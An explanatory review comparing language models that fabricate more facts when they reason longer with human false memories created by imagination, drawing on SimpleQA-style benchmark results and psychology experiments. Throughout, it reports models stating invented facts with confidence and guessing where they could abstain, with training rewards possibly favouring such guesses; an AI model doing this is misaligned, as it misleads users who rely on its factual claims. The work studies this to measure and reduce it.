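# Why longer reasoning may make language models fabricate more, and how this compares with false memories produced by elaboration in people

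## What do extended reasoning, fabrication and false memory mean?

Extended reasoning is text that a language model writes before it gives its answer, often thousands of tokens long. It has raised scores in mathematics and programming. On factual questions, some models make more false claims when they reason at length and others make fewer, and the result can depend on how researchers count these claims. Psychologists have studied a seemingly similar effect in people, who may come to remember an event that never happened after imagining it in detail. It is unclear whether the similarity is more than superficial. Answering that question requires care with terms, because papers in this field use "hallucination" for several different quantities and "more reasoning" for several different experiments.

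### How a model writes, and what reasoning adds

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For every token $x_t$ in its vocabulary, the model computes $P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, the probability that it comes next given the tokens before it. The software running the model picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The earlier tokens include the user's question, any document the user has pasted in, and the model's own output so far. The model cannot delete a token once it has been added and can only contradict it in later text.

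The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text isn't labeled as true or false. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from patterns, and a model that never learned the date can still produce a plausible one. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a dissertation by Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, it gave three different titles, all wrong. A fabrication is a specific false claim like these, which a model states as fact without support. Most papers call this a hallucination, and some use that word more broadly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025),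 also applies it to answers that conflict with the user's input.

A reasoning model generates text in the same way, but after reading the question $q$ it writes a reasoning trace $r$ before the answer $a$. Without reasoning, the model draws $a$ from $P(a \mid q)$. With reasoning, it first draws $r$ from $P(r \mid q)$ and then $a$ from $P(a \mid q, r)$, so the answer depends on what the trace contains, true or false. Special markers show where the trace begins and ends, but nothing labels a sentence inside it as recalled fact or as a guess unless the model writes a word like "maybe".

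Users could get older models to write intermediate steps by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Reasoning models write them unprompted because of how developers train them. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training as imitation of worked examples followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the successful outputs more likely. The reward often comes from a simple program that checks the final answer, and in that case nothing directly scores whether the intermediate steps are true. Wang and colleagues see no obvious difference in structure between reasoning models and the chat models they were developed from, so any difference in fabrication has to come from the training, the reasoning trace, or both.

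OpenAI tells developers to expect reasoning traces of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Its interface hides these tokens from the user, but they still take up room in the context window, the stretch of text a model can draw on at once.

### Ways of lengthening the reasoning

Most commercial models offer an effort setting, a named level that the user sends with the question. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them. The setting influences length but does not fix it. *Effort*, Anthropic's guide to the setting for its Claude models, describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".

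Developers can instead set a token budget, which for Gemini 2.5 Flash is a number from 0 to 24,576, where 0 switches reasoning off. The model may still use more or fewer tokens than the budget, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*, and Google recommends named levels from Gemini 3 onwards. Small budgets also make errors harder to measure. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on questions of fact. In one case they describe, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran out of tokens with a budget of 256 and answered "I don't know", but with 512 it completed its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer. The smaller budget looks safer in this case only because it cut the model's reasoning short.

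Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced a blunter method, which needs direct control over the model's output. Their software blocks the marker that would end the reasoning trace and replaces it with the word "Wait", so the model continues. When asked how many r's are in "raspberry", their model first counted two. After the inserted "Wait", it recounted and got three. The method raised the score on 30 competition mathematics problems from 50% to 57%, but the gains levelled off at six insertions, and blocking the marker too often could make the model repeat itself in loops.

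More recent work suggests that "Wait" adds length more reliably than it adds useful reasoning. *Budget Internalization* (2026) applied it to a small Qwen model trained with a budget of about 4,000 tokens. The model used more tokens, but the usual gains from longer reasoning did not return. A bad result from "Wait" may therefore reflect the forced continuation rather than what happens when a model reasons at length on its own.

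### Four comparisons

The claim that reasoning causes fabrication can be based on any of several experiments, and a result from one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The simplest comparison to describe is between reasoning off and reasoning on. The same model, with the same weights (the numbers learned in training), answers once without a reasoning trace and once with one. Comparing short with long reasoning also keeps the weights fixed, but the model writes a trace both times and only the length changes. The two comparisons can give opposite results even for a single model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini gave wrong answers to 82% of questions with essentially no reasoning and to 41% with about 300 tokens of it. Increasing the reasoning from 300 tokens to 3,300 raised that share by more than 15 percentage points.

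Such reversals also occur outside factual questions. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, studied how models interpret everyday words, for example whether they take "some boys play" to mean that not all of them do. In Qwen3-8B, that interpretation became 37 points more common with 128 tokens of reasoning than with none, and 22 points less common with 1,024.

Comparing a reasoning model with a model that lacks such training needs its own category, because the weights differ. The models may also differ in their training data and in how often they guess or decline when the answer is missing. The reasoning models tested in *PhantomBench* (2026) had higher hallucination rates than the non-reasoning ones, but length alone can't explain that gap. Raising the reasoning budget did not push the rate up, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, did better at medium effort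 than at low.

The fourth variable is the length of the final answer, which readers easily confuse with the length of the reasoning. A model can write 5,000 tokens of reasoning and reply with one date, or skip the reasoning and write a two-page biography full of dates, which gives it many more chances to make a mistake. The two lengths can also change independently. Anthropic reports that effort barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies.

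Researchers cannot turn reasoning off in some of the newest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that a request to do so returns an error, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the "none" setting. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, still lets users turn reasoning off at most effort levels. Comparisons between reasoning and no reasoning therefore have to come from older, smaller or open models, but researchers can still compare short and long reasoning in the newest ones. Comparing errors in the long and short traces from a single run is weak evidence about the effect of length, because models tend to write more on harder questions, where errors are more common anyway.

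### Accuracy, abstention and hallucination rate

Most of the relevant tests use closed-book questions, which a model must answer from what it learned in training, without search or documents. One question in SimpleQA is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. A grader, usually another language model, marks each final answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Declining to answer, such as by writing "I don't know", is called abstention. The grader does not check the reasoning trace, so a fabrication that appears only there does not affect the score.

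Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions twice, once after brief reasoning and once after long reasoning. The numbers are invented.

| | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 35 |
| Wrong | 20 | 35 |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 30 |
| Accuracy (correct ÷ all 100) | 30% | 35% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ all 100) | 20% | 35% |
| Abstention rate ("I don't know" ÷ all 100) | 50% | 30% |
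| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | 40% | 50% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 29% | 54% |

Accuracy and hallucination rate both rose. The model attempted 20 more questions and, in the simplest case, got 5 of them right and 15 wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are wrong, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 with brief reasoning and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 with long reasoning. An increase in either share alone would raise the rate, and the two increases need different explanations.

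This happens with real models. When Zhao and colleagues switched reasoning on in Gemini 2.5 Flash, its SimpleQA accuracy rose from 12.6% to 22.4% and its hallucination rate from 29.1% to 48.1%, while abstentions fell from about 58% of questions to about 30%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. In the invented example, the model's score falls from 10 to 0 if wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, but its F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones, rises from 40% to 41%.

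Whether a model abstains also depends on how the prompt is worded. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure. Without that instruction, Qwen3-8B answered more than 90% of SimpleQA questions wrongly.

Some benchmarks, of which *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is the best known, call the quantity in the last row of the table the hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* leaves correct answers out of the denominator to measure what a model does when it lacks the answer. OpenAI has published SimpleQA results for two of its reasoning models: o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. Leaving out correct answers raises the hallucination rate from 75% to 99% for o4-mini and from 26% to 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. On the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis'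 *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, at its high reasoning setting, so a model can evidently have a low hallucination rate at a high reasoning setting.

Answers longer than a name or a date need another measure. An answer can name the right prizewinner but invent the year, and a short-answer grader may miss the error. Factual precision is the share of the factual claims in a text that evidence supports. If the 50 answers after brief reasoning each contained four claims, and a checker found support for 170 of the 200, factual precision would be 85%. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of claims in real conversations, reports that 4.5% of claims from gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% from the older o3 were incorrect, which correspond to factual precision of 95.5% and 87.3%. Both are reasoning models, and both made between seven and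 eight correct claims per response, so a difference in the amount of information they offered explains little of the gap.

### The analogy with false memory

A false memory is a recollection of an event that never happened, or that happened differently. Elaboration means adding detail to such an event by imagining, explaining or describing it. It tends to make people more confident that the event happened. When the increase in confidence comes from imagining the event, psychologists call it "imagination inflation".

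The hypothesis extends this to language models, where writing out detail about an uncertain claim may make the claim seem known. In a person, the mistake would be an error of source monitoring, which means judging whether one saw, heard or only imagined a remembered item. In a model, the effect would have to come through the text, because writing a reasoning trace doesn't change the weights. The model writes a guess in the trace and builds on it in the next sentences, so by the time it answers, the guess is surrounded by supporting details that the model also made up. For a model, "seem known" therefore has to mean something observable, such as firmer wording, a higher probability for the answer, or an answer where the model would otherwise have abstained.

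*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) comes close to proposing this. It compares answers from the same model with and without reasoning, and suggests that longer reasoning may "over-elaborate unsupported associations" when the relevant knowledge is shaky. This is an interpretation of reasoning traces and doesn't test the analogy. If the analogy is right, text that adds detail should cause more fabrication than equally long text that makes no new claims. But elaboration might just as well lead to the right answer, because recalling related facts makes the wanted fact easier for a model to retrieve, an effect called factual priming.

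The candidate explanations for a rise in fabrication are these:

- Error compounding: an earlier false claim makes later false claims more likely.
- Associative drift: the reasoning moves from the question or the evidence toward content that is merely related or familiar. (In models that reason about images, *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) found about five times the usual hallucination rate in loosely associated steps.)
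- Loss of contact with the evidence: as the trace grows, the answer depends less on the document or image in front of the model and more on the trace.
- Growing confidence: restating and defending a guess makes the model more likely to assert it than to abstain.
- Training: reinforcement learning may favour guesses over "I don't know", in which case the length of the trace need not be the cause at all.

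## How does elaboration create false memories in people?

The comparison with human memory rests on experiments that psychologists began running in the 1990s, partly because some psychotherapy patients seemed to have acquired memories of childhood abuse that never took place. A trusted therapist could have suggested the abuse, the patient could have pictured it repeatedly, and each session could have made the story more familiar. The experiments try to separate these influences. Added detail is the most relevant to the hypothesis about language models, but it is hard to isolate, and its effect on people is smaller than textbooks often imply.

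### Imagined childhood events

In *Imagination inflation*, Garry, Manning, Loftus and colleagues (1996) asked 38 college students how confident they were that each of 40 events, such as breaking a window with their hand, had happened to them in childhood. The students answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely did not happen") to 8 ("definitely did happen"). Two weeks later, they imagined four of eight target events that they had rated as unlikely. The experimenters then pretended to have lost the original forms and asked the students to fill them in again.

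*Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review by Brewin and Andrews (2016), reports that confidence rose for 34% of imagined events and 25% of events that were not imagined, so it did not rise for most imagined events. Very large increases were rarer, with ratings jumping to 8 for 6 of 112 imagined events and 2 of 119 events that the students had not imagined.

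Later experiments mostly found small effects too. Brewin and Andrews reviewed 19 datasets on imagined childhood events. Of the 17 with a valid statistical test, 11 showed a significant effect of imagination on belief. In 13 of the 14 datasets with average ratings from before and after the imagining, ratings rose by at most one point more for imagined events than for unimagined ones. The averages stayed in the lower half of the scale. A typical participant went from thinking that an event almost certainly hadn't happened to thinking that it probably hadn't, which some psychologists describe as weaker disbelief rather than belief.

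Imagining an event might also help someone retrieve a real memory of it, and the extra confidence would then be justified. This may explain why one dataset showed a much larger effect. Sharman and Barnier had replaced most of the usual events with vaguer ones, such as giving someone a gift for no special reason. Average confidence ratings rose from about 2 to 5.5 for imagined events, but they also rose by about two points for unimagined ones. Mazzoni and Memon tried to rule out true memories by having students imagine the removal of a skin sample from the little finger, a procedure that doctors had not used in the country where the students lived. Confidence still rose, but by less than half a point.

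### Regression to the mean

A statistical objection concerns how experimenters choose the events. Because they pick events with low ratings, some ratings will rise on the second questionnaire even if nothing happens in between. A rating depends partly on what the person believes and partly on chance, such as a hasty reading of the question, and the lowest ratings tend to include a downward error that won't recur. Let $\mu$ be the average rating of all events and $r$ the correlation between two rounds of ratings with the same average and spread. On the usual linear model, an event with a first rating of $x_1$ has an expected second rating of

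$$E[x_2 \mid x_1] = \mu + r\,(x_1 - \mu).$$

If the average rating were 3 and the correlation between the two ratings were 0.8 (invented numbers), an event first rated 1 would get a 1.4 the second time, even if no one had imagined it.

Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy argued in 2001 that imagination inflation is an artifact of regression toward the mean. They ran the experiment with 43 students and 32 older adults. For events first rated 4 or lower, confidence that the event had happened rose by 1.13 points after imagination and by 0.68 points without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Confidence fell for events that participants had first considered likely, as regression predicts.

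Garry and several co-authors replied in the same year. They accepted that regression had contributed to the rises in their own data, but pointed out that it should lift imagined and unimagined events equally if both start low, so it can't explain why the imagined ones rose more. This is a convincing argument that the effect exists, and Brewin and Andrews found further support for it. Regression should push ratings of unimagined events upwards, yet in the nine datasets with significant inflation and usable averages, those ratings rose in five and fell in four. Regression still matters when estimating the size of the effect. In Pezdek and Eddy's data, ratings of imagined events rose by 1.13 points, but this was only 0.45 points more than the rise for unimagined events.

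Dudek and Polczyk (2025), in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, tested the effect again in a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the hypotheses and methods before data collection. The 279 participants in Poland rated 20 childhood events. About a week later they imagined three of six target events and wrote down what they pictured, and roughly a week after that they rated the events again. Confidence rose by 0.74 points for the imagined events and 0.18 for the other three, so the effect replicated, at about half a point.

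The researchers mainly wanted to know whether people who distrust their own memory are more susceptible, since they might rely more on whatever comes to mind. They found no sign of this. Questionnaire scores for two kinds of distrust (worry about forgetting things, and worry about remembering things that never happened) correlated with inflation at −0.06 and 0.05. Dudek and Polczyk also lowered some participants' trust by giving them a difficult recall task and false feedback about how badly they had done. Average trust fell from about 71 to 53 on the researchers' scale, but inflation did not change significantly.

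### Actions that people only imagined

Researchers can't easily check whether a student broke a window at the age of six, so Goff and Roediger (1998), in *Imagination inflation for action events*, studied memory for events that took place in the laboratory. In the first session, participants heard simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick". They carried out some of these actions, imagined carrying out others and only listened to the rest. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined performing actions one, three or five times. Some of these actions had not appeared in the first session. In the final session, participants had to recognize the statements from the first session and say whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one.

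The more often participants had imagined an action in the second session, the more likely they were to falsely remember performing it in the first. This happened even with actions that had not come up in the first session. Participants misidentified the source of the memory, which is a more specific error than a small change in confidence.

Imagining bizarre actions can also create false memories of doing them. In *Creating bizarre false memories through imagination*, Thomas and Loftus (2002) used familiar actions, such as flipping a coin, and bizarre ones, such as sitting on dice. Their 210 participants imagined actions a day after the first session and took a memory test two weeks later. False memories again became more common the more often participants imagined an action. However, the bizarre actions may have seemed plausible to participants who remembered that the experiment included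 many of them.

In the experiment in *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, participants went on a walk around a campus. Some performed actions or imagined performing them, while others watched the experimenter perform them or imagined the experimenter doing so. Imagining an action just once led some participants to remember, two weeks later, that it had really happened.

Repeatedly imagining an event has less consistent effects on beliefs about childhood. Brewin and Andrews list two experiments, with 135 and 151 students, who imagined events once, five times or not at all. Neither experiment found that imagining the events significantly increased belief that they had happened.

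### Sensory detail and invented answers

Someone who imagines an action five times probably pictures it in more detail than someone who imagines it once, so if errors rise with repetition, either the repetition or the added detail could be responsible. Thomas, Bulevich and Loftus (2003) examined repetition and detail separately, using a similar procedure with actions. When participants imagined sensory details, such as how an object looked or felt, they were more likely to remember having done the action.

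Whether people imagine any details may matter more than how many they imagine. Von Glahn and colleagues had 60 students generate zero, three or six details about childhood events. Brewin and Andrews estimated from the published graphs that belief rose by 0.21 to 0.30 points for events with imagined details and fell by 0.04 points for events without them. Going from three details to six can't have made much difference.

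Participants in these experiments know that they are imagining, but eyewitnesses may get a false detail from someone else, so they may not realize it is false. Drivdahl and Zaragoza (2001), in *The role of perceptual elaboration and individual differences*, found that people were more likely to remember seeing a falsely suggested object if an investigator followed the suggestion with questions about what the object looked like or where it was.

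Witnesses can also supply the false detail themselves. In an experiment on forced confabulation, Zaragoza and colleagues (2001) showed participants a film clip and then asked about things that had not happened in it, such as where a character was bleeding after a fall, when he had not bled. The interviewer insisted on an answer even if participants protested. She told them that some of their invented answers were correct and responded neutrally to others.

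A week later, some participants remembered seeing things that they had made up. These false memories were more common, and participants were more confident in them, when the interviewer had confirmed the invented answers. One to two months later, participants were also more likely to mention the confirmed inventions when they described the film freely. Knowing at the time that they were guessing did not fully protect them. Of the human experiments, this one most resembles a language model answering a question on which it should have abstained, although here the interviewer's confirmation also contributed to the false memories.

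### Belief without recollection

Becoming more confident that an event happened is different from remembering it. Someone may be sure from photographs that they visited New York at the age of two, yet recall nothing about the trip. A person can also picture an event clearly and doubt that it took place. Brewin and Andrews therefore separate the belief that an event happened, the experience of recollecting it, and confidence that the recollection is accurate. They count a memory as full only if the person has a recollection and is confident in it.

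Ordinary questions about memory can miss these differences. In one study, two-thirds of participants seemed to claim they remembered footage of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. No such footage exists. On closer questioning, 80% of these claims turned out to be about what participants believed rather than what they could recollect.

Imagination inflation experiments mostly measure belief that an event happened. Evidence about recollection comes largely from implantation experiments, which use much stronger suggestion. Researchers choose a childhood event that the participant's parents say never happened, such as a ride in a hot air balloon. They then tell the participant that the family has confirmed the event, or show a doctored photograph of it, and ask for details in repeated interviews.

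Brewin and Andrews found 22 datasets of this kind. On average, 47% of participants reported some recollection of the false event, however vague. The share was about 25% in studies that excluded images that participants did not experience as memories, and 15% in studies that also required evidence of confidence. The three averages come from partly different sets of studies. Even the 15% may be too high, because participants with supposedly clear memories often gave them only middling confidence ratings.

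Most of these experiments combine imagination with false testimony from a trusted source, so they can't isolate the effect of imagination. Hyman and Pentland varied imagination directly, after telling 65 students that, as children, they had spilled a punch bowl at a wedding. Of the students who followed instructions for imagining the event, 36% reported some recollection and 25% a clear memory, compared with 12% and 9% of those who only thought about it. Other experiments fit this pattern. On average, 46% of participants reported some recollection in studies with guided imagery, compared with 27% in studies without it.

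Part of the difference may come from how researchers measure memories. They usually read a participant's account and decide whether it describes a memory, and a person who has just imagined a wedding has more to say about it. When participants rated their own belief and recollection, the ratings were no higher in studies with guided imagery. In Hyman and Pentland's experiment, students who imagined the event were, if anything, less confident in their memories. In another experiment, researchers judged that 36% of participants had a false memory, but only 20% of participants said they had one.

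Imagination may also increase people's belief in false events in experiments with false feedback. In these experiments, a computer program or a psychotherapist tells participants that an event, such as falling ill after eating a certain food, probably happened to them, and participants rate their belief that it did. In Brewin and Andrews' review, eight datasets had belief increases of more than two points, and six of those eight also used guided imagery. Only one of the 11 datasets with smaller increases did. The experiments differed in other ways, including the events they suggested, so this comparison is only suggestive.

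### Source monitoring and familiarity

According to the source monitoring framework, which Marcia Johnson and colleagues developed, memories do not include a record of their origin, so people work out the source of a memory when they retrieve it. Suppose a woman imagines having broken a window as a child. She pictures the glass, a cut on her hand and her father running into the room, and she stores these details. Weeks later, she reads a question about whether she ever broke a window and recalls some of the details.

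People who have pictured a childhood event must then judge whether the details came from memory or imagination. Memories of real events usually contain more sights, sounds and context, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the effort of imagining. People can also consider whether the event is plausible and fits what else they know about their childhood. If the picture is detailed and plausible, and they have forgotten the effort of imagining it, they may mistake it for a memory.

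The two kinds of memory are similar because people use some of the same memory systems to recall the past and imagine the future, and because recollection is partly reconstruction, as Puddifoot and Bortolotti (2018) explain in *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*. False memories may also be built largely from true parts. Hyman and colleagues found that participants who talked about related facts from their own lives in early interviews were more likely to develop a false memory by the end. In another experiment, researchers falsely told students that they had once put slime in a teacher's desk. Of those who also saw their real class photograph, 78% reported some recollection, compared with 46% of those who did not.

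If people confuse imagined events with real ones because the two are alike, making them more alike should cause more errors. People often see old memories from the outside, as if watching themselves, so an event imagined from that viewpoint should be easier to mistake for a childhood memory. In two experiments by Marsh and colleagues, with 47 and 64 students, imagining an event significantly increased belief that it had happened only when participants pictured it from the outside. Dudek and Polczyk found no significant effect of vividness, which fits this explanation less well because people with vivid imagery might be expected to be more susceptible.

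The framework can also explain why so many participants resist false memories. Imagining something on instruction is unusual, and people who remember doing it can discount the resulting mental images. This would account for the low confidence of many participants in the implantation experiments, even after they gave detailed accounts.

A simpler explanation is familiarity. Thinking about an event makes it come to mind more easily later, and people may take this ease as a sign that the event happened to them, even if they never pictured it in detail. Sharman, Manning and Garry (2005) found that people became more confident that childhood events had occurred after explaining how they could have happened. Explaining is probably the form of human elaboration closest to a reasoning trace. In an earlier experiment with 67 participants, Sharman and two other colleagues found that paraphrasing a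 description of an event raised confidence about as much as imagining the event did, but Brewin and Andrews classify that increase as not statistically significant. *Imagination and Memory*, a review of the early experiments, cites evidence for both source confusion and familiarity.

If both mechanisms operate, blocking one should leave some inflation. In another experiment, Sharman and colleagues gave some participants a cue about the source by having them imagine events through their own eyes. Others received a cue about familiarity. They answered a separate questionnaire about how plausible the same events were for a typical person, which gave them another possible reason for finding the events familiar. Inflation persisted when participants received only one cue, but those who received both showed none.

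Dudek and Polczyk used the same cues. Among participants whose trust in their memory the researchers had not undermined, confidence in imagined events rose by 1.15 points with no cue, 0.63 with one and 0.40 with both. Only the difference between no cues and two was significant. Among participants whose trust the researchers had undermined, cues had no significant effect, and the rises were larger with more cues (0.52, 0.64 and 0.98). People who doubt their memory may be unable to use such cues. However, the tests for an interaction were not significant, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

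### Spreading activation

False memories can also arise when nobody has suggested or deliberately imagined anything. In a task named after James Deese, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, people study a list of words such as *baker, butter, filling, brown, dough, grain, flour, knife, wheat* and *old*. Many later recall *bread*, which was not on the list. In the two 1995 experiments that made the task popular, participants recalled the missing word for 40% of the lists in the first and 55% in the second. Many also say they remember the experience of studying the word, rather than just assuming it was there.

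One explanation is spreading activation, the idea that thinking of a concept makes related concepts easier to think of. The word *baker* brings *bread* slightly closer to mind, *dough* adds to this, and so does *flour*. In the simplest version of the theory, the contributions add up:

$$A_{\text{bread}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i,$$

where $A_{\text{bread}}$ is the activation of *bread* after $n$ list words and $s_i$ is the strength of the association from the $i$-th word to *bread*. None of the associations needs to be strong. By the end of the list, *bread* may be as active as a word the person has actually read.

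A false memory forms only when association brings up a word that was not on the list and the person fails to reject it. When *bread* comes to mind during recall, the person has to judge whether they read the word or only thought of it, which is a problem of source monitoring. On this account, people re-experience having thought of *bread* while they read the list.

A competing explanation is that people store the gist of the list alongside the exact words. Memory for the exact words fades faster, so a person who remembers only that the list was about bread fills in words that fit. The two explanations are hard to separate with this task, because a list whose words all suggest *bread* is usually also about bread.

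Both processes are useful outside the laboratory. Puddifoot and Bortolotti give the example of someone who leaves a shopping list at work. She remembers that it contained ingredients for a cake, which helps her work out that she needs butter, eggs, baking powder and flour. The same process may also lead her to wrongly recall that sugar was on the list.

Nichols and Loftus (2019), in *Who is susceptible in three false memory tasks?*, tested whether some people are generally more prone to false memories than others. The same people completed a word-list task, an imagination task and a task with misleading information about an event. How susceptible someone was in one task predicted little or nothing about how susceptible they were in the others, so it would be risky to treat "false memory" as a single phenomenon with a single cause.

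### When imagery protects memory

Forming mental images is also known to help people remember things correctly. In several experiments with word lists like the one above, people who formed an image of each item had fewer false memories of the missing word than people given other instructions. In *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences*, Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2021) tested whether imagery had the same benefit for sentences that invite an inference. For example, people who read "the karate champion hit the cinder block" often remember later that he broke it.

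Participants read 60 such sentences in Portuguese, for 4.5 seconds each. Depending on their group, they were told to imagine each sentence, memorize it or simply pay attention. Five minutes after the last sentence, they saw the sentences again with the critical word missing and filled in the gap. The table shows how often they wrote the original word (or a synonym) and how often the inferred one.

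| Instruction, and what followed each sentence | Original word | Inferred word |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1 (120 people)** | | |
| Imagine, blank screen | 41% | 36% |
| Memorize, arithmetic | 20% | 49% |
| Pay attention, arithmetic | 25% | 46% |
| **Experiment 2 (113 people)** | | |
| Imagine, blank screen | 46% | 38% |
| Imagine, arithmetic | 34% | 44% |
| Memorize, blank screen | 32% | 45% |
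| Memorize, arithmetic | 29% | 48% |

The large apparent benefit of imagery in the first experiment came from an unfair comparison. After every sentence, the imagery group had five seconds of blank screen, which they could use to rehearse it, while the other groups had to solve an arithmetic problem. The second experiment combined each instruction with each activity. Imagery reduced false inferences by 7 percentage points when the screen was blank and by 4 when participants did arithmetic. The overall effect was statistically significant, but in a Bayesian analysis the data were only about 1.5 times as likely if imagery has an effect as if it has none, which Maraver and colleagues consider inconclusive. They found much stronger evidence that imagery improved recall of the original words.

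Imagery may reduce false memories by directing attention to the particular item and away from whatever the items have in common, so that *bread* receives less activation in the first place. It may also help people reject false memories later, because someone who pictured every word on a list can reason that they would remember picturing *bread*. Psychologists call this the distinctiveness heuristic. *Suppressing False Recognition in Younger and Older Adults* discusses experiments by Israel and Schacter in which participants who had studied pictures rejected new words because the words lacked the distinctive detail of the pictures they remembered. The heuristic can't be the whole explanation, since one word-list study found that imagery reduced false memories when people recalled the words freely but not when they had to recognize them.

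Imagery makes memory more accurate in the word-list and sentence tasks but less accurate for childhood events and imagined actions. Maraver and colleagues suggest that imagination strengthens memory for whatever a person imagines, true or false. In the first two tasks, people picture something they have just read, so imagining it mostly strengthens a true memory. In the inflation experiments, they picture something that did not happen. The same explanation may apply to Goff and Roediger's procedure. Imagining breaking a toothpick might well help people remember hearing the phrase "Break the toothpick", but they are also tested on whether they performed the action, and having imagined it makes them more likely to answer wrongly.

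This explanation is plausible, but Maraver and colleagues did not record what their participants imagined. Someone who reads about the karate champion could easily picture the block in pieces, and imagery should then make the false inference more likely. Researchers could ask participants to describe their images and check whether the errors come from those who imagined the block breaking.

The tasks also differ in timing. People in the sentence experiments form their images within seconds of reading the words, while people in the childhood experiments do so many years after the supposed event, with little or no real memory to compare the image against. The forced confabulation experiment is evidence against the idea that imagery is safe while the original memory is fresh, because its participants invented details soon after watching the film and still came to remember some of them as real.

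## Do models make more false claims when they reason longer?

Making a model reason for longer before it answers is the nearest equivalent to asking a person to imagine an event in more detail. Longer reasoning sometimes produces more false claims, mainly because the model attempts questions it would have declined after less reasoning. Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest test, posting their first results in September 2025 and running further experiments until March 2026. Results from other benchmarks and newer models are more mixed.

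### Fourteen models on three benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues used three sets of closed-book questions. They sampled 800 from SimpleQA, which mostly asks for single obscure facts, and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which covers things many users want to know ("highest hockey stadium in india"). They also used all 824 questions in FRAMES, which require the model to combine several facts, for example to name the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Picasso died.

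The researchers lengthened the reasoning in whatever way each model allowed. Six models, including GPT-5 and Grok-3 mini, had effort settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had token budgets, which ranged from 256 to 2,048 for the Gemini models and from 1,024 to 4,096 for Claude. For five small open models, they inserted "Wait" into the reasoning up to 12 times.

Zhao and colleagues told the models to answer "only when you are sure of it" and otherwise to say "I don't know". With this instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of questions, so the researchers dropped it for those two. They also told Claude, in capital letters, to use its whole thinking budget. The results for these two models are therefore not directly comparable with the rest.

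Accuracy barely changed for most models. The reasoning of o4-mini became more than eight times longer with almost no change in accuracy on any benchmark. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES when effort rose from low to medium, but nothing more at high effort. The two Gemini models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smallest budgets had cut their reasoning short.

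Hallucination rates changed more:

| Model | Lengthening | Change in hallucination rate on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | low to high effort | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | about 300 to 3,300 tokens | more than +15 |
| o3-mini | low to high effort | +12 |
| GPT-5 | low to high effort | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | larger token budgets | more than +5 |
| Grok-3 mini | low to high effort | −4.4 |
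| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | about 530 to 1,580 tokens | more than −12 |

Zhao and colleagues define a consistent trend as a change of more than 2 points at each step, and the other seven models showed none. Grok-3 mini also improved on FACTS Parametric (by 8.0 points) and FRAMES (by 1.7). R1-Distill-Qwen-14B improved on every benchmark, but it started from such a high rate that it still did worse than other open models, such as Qwen3-8B.

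So longer reasoning increased fabrication in about a third of these models. The stronger and more general result is that it rarely helped. This result held when the researchers used SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. It also held when they tested four of the models on SimpleQA with a prompt that did not mention abstaining, although hallucination rates were much higher throughout with that prompt.

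Turning reasoning on usually had a better effect than lengthening it. The next table shows SimpleQA results without reasoning and with a fairly short reasoning trace. The last column is 100% minus the percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
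| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
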